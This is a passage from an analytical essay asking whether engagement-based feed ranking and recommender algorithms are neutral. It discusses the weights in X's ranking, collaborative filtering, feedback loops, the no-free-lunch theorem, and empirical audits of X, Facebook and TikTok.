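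Engineers can use this dependence for their own purposes. Mick found an unused rule in X's December code that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity". The rule uses only counts, but whoever wrote it evidently expected them to identify a kind of content. It would pass the test of input neutrality but fail that of purpose neutrality.

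### An experiment with ranked news

The recipe and the rumour are hypothetical, but D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, observed a similar process with real people. They recruited US residents online and showed them lists of ten news articles. Each list covered a single event and included two articles from each of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. The four topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither.

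A first group of 432 people saw the articles in random order, which let the researchers measure three habits:

- People clicked more on articles near the top. Moving up one place raised an article's chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get a click as the bottom one.
- People preferred articles that matched their own politics. Participants in the centre chose centrist articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and those at the extremes chose articles from their own end about one and a half times as often.
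- After clicking, people on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of the time and people on the extreme right about 47%. For everyone else the figure was between 30% and 40%.

In the main experiment, 1,534 people saw lists of articles that changed as others used them. Each click added a point to an article's popularity, and more popular articles moved up. In the setting the researchers called neutral, everyone shared one ranking, and likes and shares earned nothing extra. In the other setting, the left, centre and right groups each had their own ranking, which ignored the other groups' clicks, and a like or share earned 100 extra points. Neither setting took account of what an article said.

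In the second setting, people on the left and on the right clicked extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and centrist articles 15% to 20% less often. Participants in the centre showed no significant change. Overall, the articles people chose became significantly more extreme on every topic except climate change. The gap between what left and right chose widened on every topic except gender policies.

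D'Ignazi and colleagues explain this by combining the three habits. The most extreme users like and share most, so the articles they choose collect the most points and move up the list. Milder users on the same side then see those articles first and click on them more. A feed can therefore become more extreme for people whose own preferences haven't changed.

The "neutral" setting was neutral only in the sense that the platform added no bonuses. Every list began in random order, which would put each kind of article at an average position of 5.5. In the "neutral" setting, centrist articles ended up at an average of 2.4 and extreme-right ones at 7.7. That seems to follow from who took part, since centrist participants were the most loyal to their own kind of article and the group as a whole leaned slightly left. Compared with the random order, the setting amplified the centre a great deal.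 If the researchers had used that order as their baseline, the bonus for likes would still look bad, but the "neutral" setting would no longer seem to have no effect.

The experiment has other limits. Participants had to click on exactly one article, unlike users of a real platform, and could see whether each article was from the left, the centre or the right. The main experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers' simulations, which match the experiment well across topics and settings (a correlation of 0.88), suggest that personalisation matters more. Each topic had only three separate lists in each setting, too few for a statistical test that treats each list as one observation, though grouping clicks into blocks of ten to fifty gave the same pattern. The study measured what people clicked on, not what they believed.

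### How writers adapt

So far the set of posts has been fixed. On a real platform, people write new posts every day, and many pay attention to which posts do well.

Suppose a cook has ten spare hours a week. Each hour she spends on better recipes and photographs adds 0.01 to the probability that a viewer likes her posts, and each hour she spends starting arguments about food adds 0.002 to the probability of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply 10, an hour of cooking adds 0.01 points to her expected score and an hour of arguing adds 0.02. If both count 1, cooking adds five times as much as arguing. Arguing scores higher whenever a reply counts more than five times as much as a like. In practice each extra hour would probably add less than the one before, so she would do some of each, and argue more as the weight on replies rose.

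A cook may refuse to pick fights in her posts. But then a less scrupulous cook gets more of the audience, and if the first cook earns her living from her audience, she may eventually stop posting. The mix of posts changes in much the same way whether writers adapt or quit.

Clickbait fits the same model. A reader clicks before she knows whether the article is any good, so a weight on clicks rewards the headline much more than the article. Watch time is measured after the click, so YouTube's switch to it in 2012 made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but it also made longer videos more profitable. X may be moving in the same direction. In October Elon Musk said that the company was building models to predict viewing time and whether people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). If X gives these predictions a large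 weight, threads that promise an explanation at the end would presumably do well.

Writers can adapt without reading the code, but some read it, or read people who have. After X's January release, VentureBeat advised companies to excite users enough to reply but never enough to report a post. Mick's thread ends with long lists of what helps and hurts a post. Mick tells readers that X gives no points for a bookmark and 20 when someone copies a link, and that posting three times in a row is a bad idea.

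In November, X responded to this behaviour by adding labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Its language model, Grok, decides which posts get them. X says the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick thinks this is probably already in operation but couldn't confirm it, because one switch isn't in the public code. If he is right, X's ranking formula, which doesn't read posts, now relies partly on labels from a language model that reads them.

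### Why choosing weights is a value judgement

Li and Gao distinguish the two parts of the score. The estimate of how likely a user is to reply is a forecast, which can be right or wrong, while the decision about how much a reply counts is, in their words, "a judgment made by the platform".

Differences in scale don't fully explain the weights. Reports are rare, so a defender of neutrality could say that they need a large multiplier and that the weights mostly put signals on a common scale. A comment in X's code also gives rarity as a reason. But rarity can't explain why a report counts against a post while a copied link counts in its favour, why bookmarks count for nothing, or why X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December. The first two increases were exactly 10% each, which looks more like manual adjustment than a new measurement. Machine Learning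 At Scale, a newsletter that went through the May release, calls the formula an "engineer-tuned weighted sum".

A better defence is that the company tries out different weights and keeps whichever bring in the most revenue, without regard to anyone's opinion of recipes or rumours. This may well be true, and if so the weights are purpose neutral. But the company has still judged that the feed should serve revenue, and has chosen whether to measure that revenue over a week or over several years. Those are judgements about what matters, even though they aren't about any kind of post. If the company learns that its weights have doubled the share of rumours and keeps them for the revenue, it has also decided that the extra rumours are acceptable. Other companies describe their aims more openly. Facebook called its 2018 shift towards comments and shares "Meaningful Social Interactions".

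Whether a high weight on replies seems to favour misinformation depends on what one takes a reply to mean. In the recipe example, the replies come from people quarrelling about a rumour, so a high weight on replies helps the rumour spread. Li and Gao assume that replying takes thought while liking takes one tap. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sites, and 46.4% for posts linking to reliable sites with the same total engagement. If that pattern holds generally, a high weight on replies should work against misinformation and a low one should help it, and my invented rumour would be an exception.

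They then rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They attribute this to adding the predictions together, which means enough predicted likes can always make up for missing replies. When they held back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, unreliable sources lost exposure and total engagement didn't fall. X has since replaced the algorithm they simulated, and they judged posts by the sites they link to, not by whether the posts are true. But the simulation does show that the choice to add up the terms affects what spreads.

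### Does the ranking only reflect its users?

There is a good argument behind Judge Davila's comparison of feeds to a mirror. If nobody replied to rumours, no positive weight on replies could promote them. The system learns each user's habits separately, so someone who ignores rumours will see fewer of them than someone who often argues with them. Users can also tell the system what they don't want, and X at least gives those signals large weights. Any alternative would require the company to substitute its own taste for its users'. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) take at least a related view in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, which traces the mismatch between the feed and people's values to tensions within engagement itself.

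If the weights change but users behave as before, the recipe and the rumour change places. The ranking therefore depends on both the users and the weights. X has in effect changed its weights in this way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the company had once set the algorithm to favour replies and said that this was no longer true.

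A popularity ranking also gives users weight in proportion to how much they click, like and share. In the news experiment, people at the extremes liked and shared the most, and the items they chose moved up the lists shown to more moderate people.

A response is also treated as evidence about the person who made it. Someone who replies to a rumour to point out that it is false adds to the evidence that she replies to rumours, and the basic formula gives her correction the same weight as a reply supporting the rumour. She could press "not interested" instead, but then she would not be correcting the rumour.

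Defenders can make the weaker claim that any set of weights reflects something users do, which is true but gives no reason to prefer one set over another. A feed that gave the top places to the posts people were most likely to report would also reflect what its users do.

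## Is the learning algorithm neutral once its goal and data are set aside?

A defender of neutrality can accept that weights express judgements and that users' habits shape a feed, and still argue that neither is part of the learning algorithm. People choose the goal and produce the data, and the algorithm is a procedure that finds patterns in that data. On this view the procedure is neutral, so any skew in the results must come from the goal or the data.

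### The case for separating them

Some prominent AI researchers have argued that learning algorithms are neutral. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, wrote in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020) that data and data scientists can have biases, but machine-learning algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias". He argued that they are formulas that contain nothing about race or gender, and can't be racist any more than y = ax + b can.

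Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took a milder position in June 2020, after a program for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun blamed the training photographs, which showed mainly white people, and said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. In the argument that followed, collected by the online AI magazine The Gradient, he accepted that a model's architecture and objective can also cause bias, but held that data are the main source in modern systems. He said that choosing one standard type of network over another would not bias a system towards certain types of people.

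LeCun was probably right about Senegal, and the defence does identify something engineers can fix. Some replies also fail to refute it. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman answered Domingos that if x is biased then ax + b will be biased too. That is true, but Domingos had already said that data can be biased.

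*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) points out that many AI researchers, including Domingos, also think the human mind is an algorithm. On that view, if algorithms can't be biased, people can't be either, which is absurd. The paper therefore defends a narrower claim, that a general learning algorithm has no *social* bias before it has processed any data.

### Collaborative filtering by hand

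Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person because people with similar tastes liked them. It ignores what the items are about. In the invented example below, a tick means the user liked the film and a blank means the system has no record.

| User | Blockbuster | Thriller | Opera | Ballet | New release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Cem | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
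| Dora | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Eli | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Fay | | | ✓ | | |

To recommend a film to Fay, a simple version of the algorithm first counts how many likes each of the others shares with her. Cem, Dora and Eli share one each, and Ana and Ben share none. The algorithm then scores each film by adding up the shared-like counts of the people who liked it. The blockbuster gets 2 points (from Cem and Dora), the ballet gets 1 (from Eli), and the thriller and the new release get 0, so it recommends the blockbuster.

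Two of the three other opera fans liked the blockbuster, but so did both of the people who aren't opera fans. Fay's liking for opera is, if anything, a reason to expect her to like the blockbuster less than most people do, and the ballet more. The blockbuster still ranks first because so many people have liked it. Researchers call this popularity bias, meaning that the system recommends popular items more than their value to users justifies. The new release is at a greater disadvantage, because the program can't recommend it to anyone until somebody likes it. This is called the cold-start problem.

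A blank usually means that the person hasn't seen the film, not that they disliked it. So the fact that two in three opera fans liked the blockbuster and only one in three liked the ballet doesn't show that the blockbuster is the better bet. Eli may be the only one who has seen the ballet, in which case everybody who saw it liked it.

A programmer could correct for popularity by dividing each film's points by its total number of likes. The blockbuster then scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the ballet 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so Fay gets the ballet. Only the procedure has changed. The table and the aim of finding a film Fay will like are the same, and nobody involved has an opinion about ballet. The corrected version isn't neutral either. It favours obscure films, because one like from someone similar to Fay can put a film at the top of her list.

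The first version also makes people more alike. It recommends the opera to Ana and Ben, the thriller to Cem and Dora, and the blockbuster to Eli and Fay. If everyone watches and likes these films, Ana, Ben, Cem and Dora, who began as two pairs with different tastes, end up with identical lists. When the program scores films for Fay again, the thriller rises from 0 points to 8, while the ballet, which still has one fan, gets 2.

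### Stinson's argument

The philosopher Catherine Stinson's *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) uses collaborative filtering as its main example and argues that clean data and good intentions would not be enough to eliminate bias. Her *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) distinguishes where a bias arises from who is responsible for it, which the separation defence fails to do. "Biased data or biased people" mixes up the two, since data are a place where bias can be and people are candidates for blame. We can know that the programmers meant well and still not know whether their rules skew the results.

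Some of Stinson's examples are weaker objections to the defence than the popularity one. Take k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups. It places a fixed number of centres so that the total distance from the data points to their nearest centres is as small as possible. A planner might place two clinics in a similar way. If 50 people live at kilometre 0 of a road, 50 at kilometre 10 and 5 at kilometre 20, the clinics go to kilometres 0 and 10, and the five people at the far end travel ten kilometres each. This may well be unfair, but a defender can reply that the unfairness comes from the choice to minimise *total* distance, and that the choice of goal was never supposed to be neutral. The same reply works for Stinson's complaint that YouTube optimised for engagement, but not for Fay's film, where both procedures had the same goal.

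It is also hard to separate the goal from the procedure. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, discusses a network that LeCun's own team trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. The natural goal was to misread as few digits as possible. But the team used gradient descent, which improves a model in many small steps and needs a measure of error that changes smoothly, whereas a count of mistakes jumps by whole numbers. The team minimised the squared error of the network's outputs instead, so the training procedure helped to decide the goal.

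Even a clearly stated goal may not determine the ranking. As the example of the little-known political party showed, telling a search engine to rank by relevance doesn't settle how much a subject's popularity should count. Phillips-Brown considers the reply that the searcher's purpose settles this, and accepts it for some purposes but not all.

### Data that the system selected

In a recommender system, much of the data consists of responses to the system's own earlier recommendations. This conflicts with the defence's assumption that the data comes from outside the system.

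Suppose that 60% of users would like a certain documentary and 50% would like a certain comedy. Ten people see each film in a first trial, and by bad luck only three like the documentary while seven like the comedy. A recommender that always shows the film with the higher estimate will now show the comedy. As thousands of people watch it, its estimate falls from 70% to about 50%, which is correct but still higher than the documentary's 30%. The recommender never shows the documentary again, so that estimate stays at 30%. The system therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Unlucky trials are more common when few people take part, so this error most affects films that start with a small audience.

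According to *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, the guarantees of standard learning theory may not hold when people interact with an algorithm. The theory assumes that training data are a random sample, but the algorithm selects what people see, and people then select what to respond to.

Researchers simulate feedback loops because they can't easily rerun a platform's history without the feedback. They let artificial users choose among recommendations, retrain the system on those choices and repeat. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), users' behaviour grew more alike with each cycle, and the users whom the recommendations served worst became most like everyone else. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) ran three algorithms on film data.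 The feedback loop amplified popularity bias and changed how the system represented users' tastes. These effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon shopping data and found that each shopper's purchases became more varied, while the purchases of all shoppers together became less varied and concentrated on a few popular products. The same happened in the film example. Ana, who had liked only the blockbuster and the thriller, added an opera, which made her own list more varied but also made it the same as three other people's.

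The loop doesn't always make users more alike. In one setting simulated in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from its own choices made users less alike than one that learned from randomly chosen items did. In all of these studies, the researchers' models determine what the artificial users choose, so the results are better evidence that feedback can make users more alike than of how much it does so on a real service.

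A company can weaken the loop by showing some items at random and learning from the responses. Some people then get worse recommendations so that the system can learn about neglected items, and someone has to decide how many worse recommendations to accept. Someone who claims that bias comes from people or data can attribute that decision to people too. But if "people" covers every choice of procedure, we learn nothing about algorithms from the claim.

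### No free lunch

A famous result in mathematics seems at first to support the defence. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible objectives, every optimizer does equally well. They called this a "no free lunch" theorem. (It applies to methods that don't waste time checking the same option twice.)

For example, suppose each of three posts either interests a user or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns of interest. A search method can check two posts, and it succeeds if at least one interests the user. Every method succeeds in six of the eight patterns, whichever two posts it checks, even if it uses what it finds in the first post to choose the second. This is because, across all eight patterns, the first post is no evidence about the others.

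The same problem affects learning from examples. If there are n cases with k possible answers each, and we have seen m of them, then k^(n−m) complete sets of answers fit what we have seen, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains. The film table has 30 cells and 11 recorded likes, so if each blank could be a like or a dislike, there are 2^19 = 524,288 ways to complete it. Fay likes the ballet in exactly half of them, and the same goes for the blockbuster. Someone who treats all these tables as equally likely has no reason to recommend one film over another, however many likes the system collects from other people.

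A learning algorithm that favors no possible pattern over any other learns nothing. Collaborative filtering can make recommendations only because it assumes that people who have agreed before will agree again. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias. Even Domingos's formula has one when a program uses it to learn. As Bridewell and colleagues point out, a program that fits y = ax + b can predict only straight lines, so if the true relationship is a curve, more data won't fix the error.

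The theorem does describe a kind of neutrality, since no method has an advantage when averaged over all possible objectives. But the average counts every objective equally, and almost all of them are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses the standard result that at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be compressed by ten or more bits. The rest have hardly any pattern for a method to find.

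Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a set of equally likely objectives, the equality holds only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives another objective in the set. For Fay, this would mean that any random reshuffling of her likes was as plausible as her real ones, so opera fans would be no more likely than anyone else to enjoy ballet. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people want to solve are unlikely to meet this condition. A company's system faces one set of users with particular tastes, and some methods do better than others because their assumptions fit those tastes better.

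### When does statistical bias become moral bias?

The best reply to all this is that it concerns a different kind of bias. LeCun said during the 2020 argument that he hadn't been talking about inductive bias, which every learning method has. A preference for straight lines, for example, is an inductive bias but not a prejudice.

Dotan (2020) argues in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* that the no free lunch theorem shows accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another, and that moral, social or practical values are the natural way to decide between them. Sterkenburg replies that a factual belief about the subject can decide instead, and I think he is right. For example, a programmer may build in the assumption that opera fans tend to like ballet simply because she thinks it is true. Sterkenburg adds that practical considerations, such as how much computing a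 method needs, always play a part too. These needn't be moral either.

The reply is correct that statistical bias isn't automatically moral bias, but statistical bias can become moral bias without any change to the algorithm. Stinson's example is alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to assign pupils to online classes. The boards then couldn't hire teachers quickly enough, and children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in which students sat in alphabetical groups. All but one of about 80 students in the Z group were Asian, but their hall was as good as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged.

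The same sorting rule separated people by ethnicity in both cases. In Toronto, the people at the end of the list also went without something important, for reasons that had nothing to do with them. I think a statistical bias becomes a moral one when it regularly harms an identifiable group, the harm matters, and nothing about the task justifies it. Stinson relies on a similar definition from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called a system unfair if it denies people a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

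By this test, Fay's missing ballet film is a minor disappointment. But if the neglected films are mostly in a minority language, the people who would enjoy them don't find them, their makers can't show investors an audience, and fewer such films get made. Popularity bias against them is then a moral matter even if every like in the data is genuine. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are a more serious case. Stinson notes that manufacturers calibrated them on lighter skin, and that the devices often miss dangerously low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

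Domingos objects that correcting such biases makes algorithms worse at their job. Sometimes it does, if the job is to maximize average accuracy. Suppose 95% of users belong to a majority. A model that is right 90% of the time for them and 50% of the time for everyone else is right 88% of the time overall. A model that is right 88% of the time for the majority and 80% for everyone else is right 87.6% of the time overall. The first model is slightly better on average, but the second is only two points less accurate for the majority and thirty points more accurate for the minority. In other cases there is no such trade-off. If Fay would have preferred the ballet, correcting for popularity gives her a better recommendation by the original standard.

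Defenders can still say that the unfairness comes from how a rule is used and not from the rule itself, since alphabetical order is harmless in a phone book. Stinson largely agrees, and for this reason defines an algorithm as a set of rules *for a particular task*. The remaining disagreement resembles the one about knives and speed bumps. But a company can't defend its recommender by saying that the abstract rule is harmless, because the company is using the rule for a task. It also can't tell from clicks and likes alone whether the recommender disadvantages one group, because that requires sorting the films or the users into kinds, which an input-neutral system never does.

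## What spreads when feeds are ranked for engagement?

Platforms rarely compare their feeds with a baseline publicly, so most public evidence about what engagement ranking favours comes from outsiders who record what real or simulated users see.

### The amplification ratio

The amplification ratio for a kind of post is its share of the ranked feed divided by its share of the baseline feed. A ratio of 1 means that ranking has not changed its share, which is outcome neutrality. Researchers often subtract 1 and give the result as a percentage. If posts that set groups of people against each other make up 14.0% of a chronological feed and 18.5% of the ranked feed, the ratio is 18.5 ÷ 14.0 = 1.32, or amplification of 32%.

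Those figures come from X, where Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts in November 2024 for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Each account played one of 14 invented Americans, whose ages, home towns and politics were based on census and survey data. The language model GPT-4o read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account visited both X's ranked "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

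| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification | Implied share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | 6.1% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |

Toxic posts, meaning rude or abusive ones, had the highest ratio, but that meant only about one and a half extra posts in every hundred. Political posts had a much lower ratio but gained more than five in every hundred. The small loss among left-leaning posts could be due to chance.

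Huszár and colleagues introduced the ratio in a 2022 study of Twitter, using an experiment that assigned each user to either the ranked feed or a chronological one. They found that ranking amplified right-leaning political content. Morosini and colleagues compare each account with itself across the two feeds, which removes differences between users. However, the "For You" feed also adds strangers' posts, so their ratio measures the whole change between feeds, not just the effect of sorting. The accounts were also new, and the researchers' instructions nudged them to respond to at least one post in five, so the size of the effect may differ for people who have used X for years.

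### Angry posts and what users wanted

Hostile posts attract shares whether or not an algorithm promotes them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared, and that mentioning opponents had a stronger effect than using emotional language. But this doesn't show what ranking adds, since people may follow accounts that attack their opponents because they enjoy the attacks.

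In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues controlled for whom people follow. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, in February 2023. The users rated all the posts in random order.

Users rated the ranked posts 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) angrier than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological posts. Among political posts the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which would raise that share to 77%. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Ratings by the language model GPT-4 showed the same pattern, so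 the result doesn't depend only on how partisan readers see each other's posts.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Overall, users liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), but they liked the ranked political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that looks only at behaviour could conclude that users want a kind of political post they say they'd rather not see.

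Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's twenty or so posts by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger, more happiness and less partisan material than the engagement feed, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side. It cut attacks on the reader's own party, while attacks on the opposing party stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted posts by favoring the less hostile one avoided much of this problem. Because the new feeds drew on only about twenty posts per user, half of them already picked for engagement, the test can't show what a platform could do with its full supply.

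Ranking by survey answers could also cost platforms advertising revenue if people spend less time scrolling. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks. But some companies already mix survey answers into their rankings and have found that this can help keep users.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The study may also understate the effect of ranking. If writers have learned that anger does well, they post more of it, and the chronological feed becomes angrier too.

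Epstein and colleagues followed this up with 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They asked people about their values and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated moderately with their own (0.30), but among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, rule-following and societal security, and demoted posts about caring for others.

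Replies may explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded responses, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted them far more heavily than likes. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it. The researchers haven't tested this directly, and the responses they could label came from just 149 people.

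### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

Facebook's staff had worried about something similar years earlier. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe how the company rebuilt its ranking in 2018 around what it called meaningful social interactions. Its internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Before further adjustments, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a quarrel with 20 likes and ten significant comments would earn 320.

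Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. The company also had a commercial reason, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. After the change, time on the site fell, but the decline in comments slowed.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that a provocative list about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from critics, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted a different formula, and politicians may be happy to blame Facebook for their own tone,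 but Facebook's data scientists had no such motive and reached much the same conclusion.

Critics focused on the angry emoji. Nieman Lab (2021), which covers journalism, notes that each emoji reaction counted five times as much as a like, and that a 2019 report found angry reactions dominating many pages. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objects that "love" also counted for more than a like, and that users clicked it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". This is good evidence that Facebook didn't design the weights to reward anger, but angry posts could still have benefited. If the typical political post drew more anger than the typical recipe drew love, the weights would boost political posts more than recipes, even though love was about 25 times as common overall.

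Facebook's staff also identified a likely cause. The ranking boosted posts that a model predicted would keep drawing comments and shares as people reshared them. In tests, reducing this boost for posts about civic life and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to all subjects if that would significantly reduce the company's measure of interactions. From then on, Facebook couldn't claim it didn't know about the effect, although its purpose was still to increase engagement, not outrage.

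The remedy also meant treating posts differently according to their subject, so it was not input neutral. Facebook went further in 2021 and began reducing political content in general. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, records that the policy applied worldwide by July 2022 and that the company reversed it in January 2025. News also lost visibility, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The leaked findings therefore describe a ranking that Facebook has since changed several times.

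It's less clear whether the 2018 formula helped one party. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study of local party pages in the US. By early 2019, total shares of Republican pages' posts had doubled relative to those of Democratic pages, although Democratic pages posted more often. The timing roughly fits the formula change, but the researchers said it was difficult to be sure of the cause.

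### Does hostility hold people's attention?

Engagement ranking can favour hostile posts only if hostility produces engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 people who installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group if a program predicted that at least three in ten readers would call it toxic. This removed 7% of the posts and comments the group would have seen.

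People in this group spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook (about 9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers' overall index of engagement fell by just 0.054 standard deviations, so toxic posts seem to hold attention only slightly. People also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites such as Reddit, which suggests that a company that cleaned up its feed when its competitors did not would lose some attention to them. The toxicity of participants' own posts fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

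A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain why. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Participants found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version, but a hateful post less entertaining. Someone can dislike a hateful post and still click to read the argument beneath it, and a ranking algorithm would count that click in the post's favour.

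The extension hid posts only after the platforms had ranked them, so this experiment measures how hostility affects engagement, not how much the platforms amplify it. Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the site. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering made offensive content less visible but didn't change how users behaved. The Nextdoor trials were far larger, but the browser study recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, and heavy Twitter users may well respond to hostility differently from people discussing neighbourhood matters.

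*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a more drastic experiment, in which an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts for a month. Their time online fell by 35%, and they shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Those who had been most interested in toxic posts shared 34% fewer. Some of these users had in effect trained their feeds to show them toxic posts, and the random feeds no longer did so. But since time online fell more than toxic sharing did, the average user seems to have shared more toxic posts per minute, perhaps because people who wanted such posts looked harder for them.

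### Do feeds favour one party?

Recent evidence from X mostly agrees with the 2022 study. Epstein and colleagues say their results fit those of a randomised study of X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues (2026), which also found that it amplified conservative content. In the experiment with AI-run accounts, the ranked feed showed left-leaning users 22% more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, and right-leaning users 24% more. It showed right-leaning users 17% fewer left-leaning posts, while left-leaning users saw about the same number of these in both feeds. Left-leaning users also saw 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while the number hardly changed for right-leaning users.

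Replies can't fully explain this, because the AI-run accounts never replied to anything. But they could open the replies under a post, and X may have treated that as interest. Morosini and colleagues also changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts while keeping their behaviour the same. On average this made little difference. It made a difference for particular invented people in 26 of 252 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 13, but not in a consistent direction.

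TikTok users have much less control over their feeds than X users do, so their own choices are less likely to explain a partisan tilt in what they see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with automated accounts between April and November 2024. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party. The researchers then recorded TikTok's recommendations for six days, collecting more than 280,000 videos in all. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side than Republican accounts did.

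Attack videos account for most of the second gap. Democratic accounts saw more anti-Democratic videos (14.2%) than Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones (5.8%). Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both.

Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok's feed would contain if only likes, comments, views and follower counts mattered. The feed's actual tilt toward attacks on Democrats was considerably larger than the models predicted, so those measures of popularity don't appear to fully explain it. But TikTok reportedly also predicts how long people will watch, and outsiders can't see those predictions. The researchers calculated how strong a hidden signal would have to be to explain the gap, but they say they can't tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it. They could classify only the 23% of videos that had usable transcripts.

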